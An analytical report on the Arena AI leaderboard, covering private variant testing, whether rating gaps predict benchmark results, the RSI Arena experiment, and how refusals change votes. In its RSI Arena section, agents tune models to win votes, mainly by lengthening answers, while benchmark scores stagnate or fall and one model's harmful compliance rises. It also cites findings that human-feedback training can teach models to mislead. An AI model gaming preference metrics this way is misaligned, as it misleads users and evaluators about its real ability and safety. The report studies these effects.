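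The copy trained on the most Arena data raised the ArenaHard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, making up a deficit of about 200 rating points, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues described the change in win rate as a relative gain of 112%, but concluded that it was specific to Arena and did not reflect a generally more capable model.

LMArena replied that the experiment did not involve Arena's leaderboard. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result does not measure how many human votes the training would win. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that figure describes models in general and may not hold for one trained on very similar prompts.

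The experiment also doesn't establish that the gain came from Arena data in particular. The copy trained without it may have lacked ordinary conversation, so chat data from another source could have helped as much. MMLU is a narrow check on other abilities, because a model can become much better at explaining or following instructions while its multiple-choice score stays the same. The experiment makes it plausible that Arena data can produce a large gain on Arena's kind of prompt, but the 200 points are not an estimate of how much any company has gained on the leaderboard.

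### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current rules allow companies to test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing.

LMArena did adopt other safeguards. In its 2025 reply, it planned to mark a model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the model's developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A broader rule took effect on 18 September 2025. Under this rule, any model that was on the site anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" rating until it gets enough fresh votes, though the rule no longer specifies how many. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also introduced a public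 list of retired models from 15 June 2025.

Other rules address the problem that Llama 4 Maverick exposed. A company that wants a model's rating on the list before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules make it harder to advertise one model's rating and release another, but a company can still tune the model it releases to win votes.

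As written, Arena's sampling rules have become more even. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current version drops that example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

### Arena's customers

Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses data from Arena's users to analyse models' performance. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the service reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026, up from 30 million in December. AI labs and other businesses pay based on usage, so the revenue is not guaranteed to continue.

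This gives Arena a reason to keep large labs satisfied and gives labs another way to learn what Arena's voters like. Arena also has a reason to protect its reputation, since labs would have little use for a ranking nobody trusted. The Next Web does not report any customer buying a better rating.

LMArena, now called Arena, promised when it became a company in 2025 that its leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider. It repeated the claim when it raised funding in October 2026, as reported in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena publishes the code behind its ratings and a fraction of the votes, which lets outsiders check how it calculates them. But Singh and colleagues found that the public data left out battles with private variants, so outsiders could not see how many other variants a model's developer had tested first.

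## Does a gap predict differences on hard tasks?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers score for correctness or success, not appeal. The claim that Arena's ratings agree with such benchmarks can mean that stronger models generally do better on both, that the higher-rated of two top models will solve more hard tasks, or that the size of the rating gap shows how many more. Good evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

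### The general trend

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order, 0 means that their rankings are unrelated and −1 means that one ranking reverses the other. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. A rating that partly reflects ability should therefore correlate with many benchmarks.

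Models with higher ratings from votes also tend to score higher on benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) scored 60 language models on 44 tasks, including medical questions, summaries and dialogue. The average score correlated at about 0.86 with Arena's ratings, although a few tasks accounted for much of the correlation. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) also found a correlation of 0.86 between human votes on Estonian answers and results on exam questions. In October 2026, an experiment called RSI Arena found a rank correlation of 0.73 between votes and benchmark progress among ten newly trained models.

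A current leader is therefore likely to be better at most kinds of task than a model rated several hundred points below it. But readers usually want to choose between models near the top, and few need a leaderboard to choose between models so far apart.

### Why the trend weakens near the top

Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend heavily on which models a benchmark covers. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks are more likely to rank those models differently.

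Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Height helps predict who is good at basketball in the general population, but it helps much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

Part of a model's benchmark score goes along with its rating. The rest depends on things that the rating doesn't capture, such as how much mathematics the developer included in training. Among models with similar ratings, the first part hardly varies, while the rest can vary as much as before. Suppose the correlation across all models is r, and the ratings in a smaller group have a fraction u of the full spread. The correlation within the group is then

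r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With a correlation of 0.9 and a quarter of the spread, this is 0.225 / 0.49, or about 0.46. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves, the correlation also gives the probability that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen models has the higher benchmark score:

1/2 + arcsin(r′) / π

| Spread of ratings in the group | Correlation | Higher-rated model also scores higher |
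|---|---|---|
| Same as all models | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 65% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

Arena's top ten is closest to the last row of the table. In November it spanned only 26 points, about a ninth of the range on an Arena page listing strong models at different prices (1,274 to 1,506). If the correlation across all models were 0.73 instead of 0.9, it would fall to 0.11 among models spanning a tenth of the full spread, and the higher-rated of two such models would score higher only 53% of the time.

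The calculation assumes that benchmark scores rise steadily with ratings and that the unexplained part is as large among top models as elsewhere. Either assumption could be wrong, but Maimon and colleagues give a reason to expect a large unexplained part. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for results on many tests, and found eight. These included following instructions, understanding long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with Arena ratings of 1,322 and 1,316 had clearly different strengths across the eight.

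### Current top models on hard tasks

Several comparisons from late 2026 allow a direct check. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives Bradley-Terry ratings for 39 language models that played chess, where the rules decide the winner. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Arena's leaderboard for agents gives another order.

| Model | Text rating | Chess rating | Place among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
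| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,648 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,372 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | – | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 1,315 | 1 |

Carbon ranks first in both text and chess, but it leads Argon by 7 points in text and 276 in chess. Its expected score against Argon is therefore 51% in text and 83% in chess. Argon leads Fable 5.2 by 18 points in text, about twice the margin of error on that gap. Argon is also ahead in chess, but in the agent ranking Fable 5.2 is first and Argon is eleventh.

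Part of the difference comes from how long each model thinks. In the chess games, Carbon averaged 16,255 tokens per turn and Argon averaged 2,993. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 11,455 and finished 87 points above Argon, although its text rating in September was only 1,494. A model can have several reasoning settings, and a text rating collected at one setting may not apply to hard tasks run at another.

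The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Four Anthropic models released within about four months in 2026 show how the index can differ from votes. The table uses scores from Epoch AI and Arena ratings from November, including 凤凰网's figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Release | Text rating | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 1,503 | 155.6 |
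| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 1,501 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1,482 | 158.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1,504 | 161.0 |

The index rises with every release, while the text rating stays level and then dips by about 20 points for Opus 4.8. That dip is twice the largest margin of error in Arena's top ten, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The index's rise is less certain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1 and includes the scores of all three later models. The benchmarks suggest an improvement that the votes don't show, but the index is too imprecise to establish that voters missed a real one.

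*Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also do better on standardised tests than in votes. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top ten at the end of November, but GPT-6 Astra came third in the chess ratings.

A correlation calculated from a few top models can take almost any value. *DR-Arena* (2026) compares Arena's ratings for models that search the web with two benchmarks for long research tasks. The rank correlation was −0.90 for one benchmark, across six models, and 0.40 for the other, across four. The two benchmarks have almost the same name and similar aims, so these figures reflect the small samples more than how people vote.

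### Why points do not convert into success rates

Even a perfect measure of general ability would not translate into a fixed number of solved tasks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capabilities index to its expected score. The score rises slowly with the index when the benchmark is far too hard or nearly solved, and quickly in between. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 mini had an index of 142.0 and solved 78% of problems on a mock mathematics competition, but 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. GPT-5 nano, with an index three points lower, solved 8% on FrontierMath.

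Suppose an improvement multiplies a model's odds of solving any task by 1.5. On tasks it solved half the time, its success rate rises to 60%. On easy tasks it may rise from 95% to 96.6%, and on very hard ones from 5% to 7.3%.

A rating from votes adds further unknowns. Suppose that voters always choose a correct answer over an incorrect one when they notice the difference, and otherwise split evenly. Let h be the share of prompts that are hard, d the probability that a voter notices when only one answer is right, and a and b the two models' success rates on hard prompts. If the models do equally well on everything else, the first model's win rate is

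P = 1/2 + h × d × (a − b) / 2

The table shows the gap that would result if one model solved 60% of hard tasks and the other 40%.

| Share of hard prompts | Voters notice | Win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Always | 60% | 70 points |
| All | Half the time | 55% | 35 points |
| A fifth | Always | 52% | 14 points |
| A fifth | Half the time | 51% | 7 points |

A very useful difference on hard tasks could thus produce a gap as small as Carbon's lead over Argon. A difference in style could easily hide that gap or produce one of the same size on its own, since one standard deviation of extra length corresponded to about 43 points in LMSYS's regression. A reader would need to know h, d and the effect of style to infer success rates from a gap, and the leaderboard does not provide all of these.

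Two similar gaps between current models in Arena's text ratings correspond to very different gaps on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 19 points in Arena's ratings, and Opus 5.5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 22. Souissi reports index scores of 60 for Carbon, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Kimi, which are differences of 1 point and 13 points.

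Two measures can also agree on the order of models but disagree on the distances between them. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight AI models judge Arena battles and calculated ratings for 55 language models from each judge's decisions. These ratings had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with human ratings, but were off by an average of 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge. The AI judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low, which stretched the gaps. Using the judges' degree of preference, instead of only which model won, reduced the average error to about 18 points. A high correlation with a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the gaps are the right size.

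### Ten models trained from one base

Most comparisons mix models of different sizes and ages. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed both differences by giving ten AI agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, a copy each of the same NVIDIA base model. The base model had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It has about 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time. Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 of credit to turn its copy into the best assistant it could. The instructions named no target benchmark, but the agents knew that their models would be scored on held-out tests and judged by people.

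The researchers ran 16 capability benchmarks and four safety benchmarks. They measured progress as how far a model's score had moved from the base model's score toward that of NVIDIA's own finished assistant, expressed as a percentage of the distance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6%, NVIDIA's assistant 66.0% and the Astra-trained model 46.0%, so the Astra-trained model had covered 61% of the distance. A model's overall progress is its median over the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant clearly outscored the base model.

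People then compared the models blind, at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online, using their own questions or ones from a bank. Of their 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the researchers' checks. The ratings use 795 of these, leaving out comparisons that involved web search. The main version of the ratings adjusts for length and formatting.

| Model trained by | Style-adjusted rating | Benchmark progress | AIME 2026 score |
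|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 76% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 | 47% | 11.2% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 | 42% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 52% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 | 57% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 35% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 41% | 10.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 45% | 66.7% |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 32% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 41% | 10.0% |

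Progress and ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 without the style adjustment and 0.72 with it. With ten models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.65 only 5% of the time, so some real relation is likely. But without the Astra-trained model, which led on both measures, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls to about 0.62. The models in second to fifth place were within 36 rating points of each other, and their benchmark order was almost the reverse of their order in the votes. With roughly 145 votes per model, each rating has a margin of error of around 50 points, so the order of these four in the votes is uncertain.

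Individual benchmarks differed widely in how well they matched the unadjusted ratings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, rated by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts, rated by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
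| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

WildBench's 0.95 is high, but it isn't evidence that votes track correctness, because an AI judge comparing chat answers does something very similar to a voter. AI judges also don't always agree with people this well. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings by an AI judge with Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 74% of pairs agreed. SciCode and GPQA are better evidence for the votes because they have right answers.

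The exception is the Muse-trained model, which placed eighth of ten in votes despite solving two-thirds of the AIME problems, three times the score of NVIDIA's assistant with its reasoning mode off. Its agent had trained it on long written reasoning. It could write at least 32,768 tokens on AIME, but only 2,048 in the human comparison. In 8.6% of its answers in that comparison, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to ask for a final answer. Voters may have been right to mark down the answers they saw, but the benchmark had tested the model under different conditions.

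Another reason for the low correlation for AIME is that the test was too hard to rank the ten models reliably. It has only 30 problems, and nine of the models scored 20% or less, including three that scored zero. A difference of one or two problems could change the order of most of these models.

### When the agents learned from votes

In a second stage, each agent received the battles that its own model had played and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers then reran the benchmarks and collected new votes, using NVIDIA's unchanged assistant as the reference. Eight of the ten models narrowed their style-adjusted rating gap to that assistant, and the median gain was 28 points. Median benchmark progress rose by only 2 percentage points. The changes in ratings and in benchmark progress had a rank correlation of −0.19.

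The DeepSeek-trained model gained the most in votes, moving from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind. Its benchmark progress rose by 4 percentage points, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points in votes, but its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points. Much of that drop came from formatting, because 1,435 of its 1,584 answers on GPQA Diamond no longer ended with the line that the scoring program reads. But its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, also fell from 25.0% to 16.3%.

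These cases show that a model can gain many rating points without a matching gain on benchmarks. But the correlation of −0.19 is only weak evidence that rating gains and benchmark gains are unrelated. A change in a gap combines the errors of four ratings, and with so few votes its margin of error is around 90 points, far more than the median gain. Most models' benchmark progress also changed by 4 percentage points or less. Even if better skills win votes, the link might not be visible in ten such noisy changes.

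According to their records, some agents noticed incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals in the feedback and tried to correct them. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, then changed its model's instructions and training to produce longer answers. Across the first stage, the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes, and typical answer length had correlated with the unadjusted ratings at 0.78, slightly more strongly than benchmark progress had. But the Step-trained model gained 98 points in the second stage while its answers stayed about the same length.

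### Safety scores of the same ten models

The instructions to the agents did not mention safety, and the results varied. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, and FORTRESS measures the risk in its answers to prompts designed to get dangerous help. Lower scores are safer on both. MASK tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie, and BBQ tests whether it avoids social stereotypes. Higher scores are better on these two.

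| Model trained by | Rating | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS | MASK | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 | 34.4 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 92.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 | 1.2 | 23.1 | 72.2 | 84.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 1.2 | 34.8 | 67.1 | 93.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 | 2.6 | 43.0 | 63.0 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 1.0 | 18.9 | 67.7 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
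| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 60.3 | 86.8 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 12.2 | 32.4 | 71.6 | 74.6 |

The base model had scored 16.9 on StrongREJECT, so three of the agents made their models more harmful by this measure. When the ten models are ranked by each column, rating has no relation to harmful compliance on StrongREJECT. Higher-rated models tended to be riskier on FORTRESS, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and slightly less honest on MASK, but chance could explain both. Only BBQ scores clearly rose with rating, with a correlation of 0.79, and BBQ may partly measure capability because its questions require careful reading.

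Rating gains did not reliably predict changes in StrongREJECT scores either. In the second stage, the MiniMax-trained model's StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 as its rating improved. The DeepSeek-trained model gained more rating points, but its score fell from 12.2 to 1.2.

The experiment used one small base model and ran each agent only once, so a second run might have produced a different assistant. The finished models were also far weaker than those at the top of Arena, so the correlations can't be assumed to hold for leading models. The experiment is more useful as a source of counterexamples, because rating, capability and safety changed separately in models that started out identical.

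### Can voters tell which answer is right?

People can usually tell that an answer is incomplete or off topic without solving the problem themselves. In the first stage of RSI Arena, researchers included battles where one answer had nothing to do with the question, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Checking a proof or a medical claim takes much longer, and voters don't have to do it. Nearly a quarter of the ordinary votes failed the researchers' checks, which included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. Even voters who read both answers in full may be unable to check a calculation.

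Voters may prefer a wrong answer to a hard prompt if it sounds more confident than the right one. *Human feedback is not gold standard*, a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo cited by Huang and colleagues, found that people notice fewer errors in confident answers. Huang and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people.

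Expert voters should be better at judging answers to hard tasks, but the evidence is indirect. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better against Grok 4.1 on Arena Expert than in the general ratings, but the prompts and voters were both different, so voter expertise may not explain the change. RSI Arena collected some of its votes at a research conference, where many visitors knew language models well, though not necessarily the subject of a given question, such as tax law. Longer answers still won most battles, which could reflect a bias or could mean that the longer answers were more complete.

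Voters may favour models that are more often correct, even without checking many answers. Ratings correlate with scores on GPQA (0.77) and SciCode (0.82), although voters mostly asked about other things. A model that can solve hard science problems probably also explains ordinary subjects better, and voters can notice that. This is a reason to trust large gaps as a rough guide to ability, but gaps are much less useful for comparing two models that explain things equally well and differ only on problems voters can't check.

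### What votes capture that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks have weaknesses too, including sensitivity to answer format. The Step-trained model in RSI Arena scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, below the untrained base model, because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required final line. A person could have understood many of those answers. The GLM-trained model also lost most of its score on a long-document test because it left out a prefix.

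Developers can also train for a benchmark, on purpose or by accident. Two of the ten agents found benchmark questions in public training data and removed them, and one of the two, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, deleted more than 200,000 rows in two days. Other developers may not look as carefully, and a model that has seen the questions can score well without being able to solve similar ones. Arena's users write new prompts every day, which makes the answers harder to memorise, although some prompts recur.

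Most real requests also have no single correct answer. Someone who asks for advice or a clear explanation needs a model that understands the request and completes the task. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) evaluated models in longer conversations across European languages. For five models, its ranking agreed with Arena's on eight of ten pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.60), but with that of BrowseComp, a web research test, on only five (0.00). Tau was 0.40 with GPQA Diamond and 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that votes reflect conversational skill better than hard benchmarks do.

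A company choosing a writing assistant may therefore learn more from a lead in votes than from a lead in competition mathematics. A company choosing a model to write scientific software would get more direct evidence from SciCode or its own tests. Results on a benchmark that resembles the work and has no known leaks should outweigh a small rating gap.

### Do ratings measure persuasion?

Some critics suggest that votes reward the more convincing answer, whether or not it is right. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, not how well models perform in long, consequential tasks. Its evidence is Singh and colleagues' study of private testing, which did not measure persuasion.

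Persuasion plausibly explains some of the differences in ratings. Voters like longer answers and miss errors in confident ones, and companies have a reason to train models to win votes. But the correlations with science and programming tests would be surprising if ratings had nothing to do with ability. Persuasiveness and ability may also rise together, because a more capable model can usually argue better for both correct and wrong answers. Ratings that rise faster than expected would not by themselves be evidence of persuasion, because better reasoning or a change in Arena's voters or methods could have the same effect.

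Researchers could test this hypothesis by collecting votes on hard prompts with known solutions and showing the solution to half of the voters, chosen at random, before they vote. If persuasion matters much, models that write convincing wrong answers should have lower ratings among the voters who saw the solutions. If the two groups produce nearly the same ratings, voters either spotted the errors without help or didn't base their votes on them. Asking voters which answer they believed was correct would distinguish these explanations.

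## How do refusals move a rating?

Refusals usually lose votes. Arena voters judge responses to their own requests, so their votes reflect what a refusal is worth to someone who wanted an answer, not to people the answer might have harmed.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how refusals affect votes in 49,938 Arena battles where the user wrote only one prompt before voting. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request on grounds of safety, law or propriety, such as a request for help hacking a computer. In a technical refusal, the model cites its own limits, for example when it is asked for today's gold price but has no live data. In a disclaimer, the model raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

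Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorted the answers into five categories. It chose the right category for 88% of the labelled answers held back from training. Pasch then ran it on all 99,876 answers in the battles. The score in the last column counts a tie as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Tied | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
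| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% | 0.515 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 0.520 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 31% | 39% | 0.455 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 0.355 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 0.285 |

These averages include battles in which both models refused. Ethical refusals won only 4% of battles against normal answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of such battles, but their average in the table matches that of normal answers, partly because some of their opponents refused outright.

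Classifier errors probably make the penalty look too small. Pasch chose the labelled answers from battles containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", so 17% of them were ethical refusals, compared with 2.7% of all answers. When refusals are this rare, misclassifying even a small share of normal answers can make them a large part of the supposed refusals. If the classifier mistook one normal answer in 200 for an ethical refusal, about 435 of the 2,655 supposed refusals would be normal answers. If those won 36% of their battles, the real refusals won about 2.5%.

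### Sensitive prompts and longer refusals

Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate speech and requests for help with crimes. The filter left 70% of them unflagged. Many of the unflagged prompts were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game.

Ethical refusals won 11% of battles on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. They won 15% on prompts about illegal activity, 17% on hate speech (based on only 41 refusals), and 5% each on sexual and violent content.

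Pasch concludes that voters accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. But the other model is also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and a refusal does better when the other model doesn't give a helpful answer. Ties were more common on flagged prompts (45% versus 38%), which fits this explanation. Pasch's comparison doesn't adjust for the other model's response, so it is weak evidence that voters approved of these refusals.

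The wording of a refusal also matters. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 15, and lost 6 points less often. That would raise a refusal's score from 0.285 to about 0.36, a third of the way to a normal answer's score. Refusals that were one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt won only 1.6 points more often. Longer refusals may contain reasons or useful alternatives, so padding a refusal might not have the same effect.

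### Converting refusals into points

Each time an ethical refusal replaces a normal answer, the model's score in that battle falls by an average of 0.515 − 0.285 = 0.23. If this happens in five more battles per hundred, the expected score falls by

0.05 × 0.23 = 0.0115

or 1.15 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the five refusals cost about 8 points. One more refusal per hundred costs about 1.6. On Arena's list of 30 November 2026, 8 extra points would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to fifth.

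This estimate assumes that the model is about as strong as its opponents, that it would have given normal answers of average quality if it had not refused, and that voters still react as they did in Pasch's data. It also counts ties as half wins. If the rating excludes ties, the same five refusals lower it by about 12 points.

A model's rating may also fall further if its company makes it stricter while rivals stay the same. Pasch's regression, which adjusts for the models and for the opponent's kind of answer, attributes 37 percentage points fewer wins and 32 points more losses to an ethical refusal. That lowers the score by about 0.35, compared with 0.23 in the simple average, which is lower because it includes battles where the opponent also refused. At 0.35, five refusals per 100 battles would lower the rating by about 12 points.

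A small rating gap can come from refusal policy alone. Suppose two models answer equally well when they don't refuse, but one refuses 2% of requests and the other 7%. The stricter model would rate about 8 points lower, although it is no less capable.

A reader also can't tell from the rating gap whether the refusals were right. By Pasch's figures, refusals scored about 0.335 on flagged prompts and 0.26 on the others. A model that refuses three more prompts per hundred loses about 3.8 points if the filter flags all three and 5.3 points if it flags none. That 1.5-point difference is smaller than the margin of error of every model in Arena's November top ten. A model can likewise gain points by dropping needless refusals, which makes it more useful, or by answering harmful requests, which makes it less safe.

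### Why dangerous requests barely count

Whether a model refuses or answers harmful requests has little effect on its rating because such requests make up a small share of the prompts. *EvalTree* (2025), a study of language models' weaknesses, found that OpenAI's filter flagged 4.72% of the prompts in a set of Arena battles. The true share of toxic prompts is probably higher, since the filter misses some, but an earlier version of Arena's data put the figure at 3%.

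Suppose one model refuses every flagged prompt and another answers them as successfully as it answers other prompts. With Pasch's scores, refusing lowers the first model's score by 0.18 per flagged prompt. The total loss is about 4 rating points if 3% of prompts are flagged and about 6 if 4.72% are.

*EvalTree* allows a second estimate, from battles in which the filter flagged only one answer as toxic. The flagged answer won 51% of these battles and lost 28%, and 21% were ties. If two models split this way on 3% of prompts and are even on the rest, the more compliant model leads by only 2.4 rating points.

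Both estimates probably exaggerate the effect of dangerous requests, because the filter also flags insults and sexual or violent fiction. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help with a serious crime. One model always helps, the other always refuses, and the voter always prefers the help. If the models are otherwise equal, the compliant one wins 50.05% of battles, a rating lead of about a third of a point. Detecting that lead would take millions of votes between the two models, although the difference in their behavior would matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy them.

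### Do newer voters still dislike refusals?

The battles in Pasch's data come from the same public set of 57,477 in which two early versions of GPT-4 ranked highest, so the answers date from 2023 and early 2024. Companies have since changed when and how their models refuse, and the voters may have changed too.

A more recent analysis of several preference data sets, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.), also found that LMArena's users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Training on Arena's data after relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. A developer can therefore use Arena's data without training a model to comply with harmful requests, but the public rating still counts the original votes.

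In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025 and found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers. This category includes disclaimers and phrases such as "I don't know". It would include many refusals, but also a helpful answer that begins with "This might help", so the result does not isolate the effect of refusing.

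Arena's voters also seem to give little credit for caution in general. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Arena's votes with two other preference datasets, MultiPref and PRISM. People in those datasets favoured less harmful answers and answers with more ethical considerations, while Arena's voters showed roughly no preference for either. An average near zero could hide opposite reactions, for example if voters like a sensible warning about medicines but dislike a lecture about a joke. Arena's prompts also gave voters fewer chances to express such a preference. The two answers differed in ethical considerations in 19% of Arena's comparisons, against 48% in PRISM, which concentrates on questions about values.

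Refusals cause much less dissatisfaction outside battles. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' replies to models in conversation. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in a data set from LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The share was about the same whether users had reacted positively or negatively, so most complaints were about poor answers. Some praise went to models that had complied with inappropriate requests, often from users trying to get around a model's safety rules.

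These results make it likely that voters still penalise refusals, but they don't give a current win rate for refusals. Pasch published the classifier, so anyone could run it on newer public votes and recalculate how many rating points refusals lose a model.

### AI judges are more lenient

Many developers use language models instead of human voters because the models are faster and cheaper. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tests whether such models treat refusals the way users do by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena battles that users judged.

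| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Tied | Lost | Score, ethical refusal | Score, technical refusal | Score, normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 41% | 51% | 0.285 | 0.355 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 0.405 | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 0.345 | 0.285 | 0.515 |

The jump in win rate from 8% with users to 31% with GPT-4o overstates how much more GPT-4o favors ethical refusals. They lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users, and the extra wins came from battles that users had more often called ties. If GPT-4o had split those extra ties evenly between the two answers, ethical refusals would have won 19%. Counting ties as half wins removes this effect, and ethical refusals still score clearly higher with GPT-4o (0.405) than with users (0.285).

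Users scored ethical refusals lower than technical ones, while both AI judges did the opposite. The judges gave ethical refusals higher scores than users did, and this seems to depend on the ethical reason for refusing rather than a general tolerance of refusals, because GPT-4o scored technical refusals about the same as users did and Llama scored them lower.

Pasch calls this "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and perhaps also to rate such refusals highly when other models make them. That is plausible, but the study covers only two judges and does not examine how their developers trained them. Pasch also takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. When a user asks for help with a crime, a judge's preference for a refusal may match what a company wants better than the user's preference does.

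A developer who uses an AI judge to forecast an Arena rating would expect a cautious model to rate higher than it will, especially if the judge is GPT-4o. Five more ethical refusals per hundred battles would lower the rating by 8 points based on users' votes, but by about 3.5 based on GPT-4o's scores and about 6 based on Llama's.

### When refusals change what people ask

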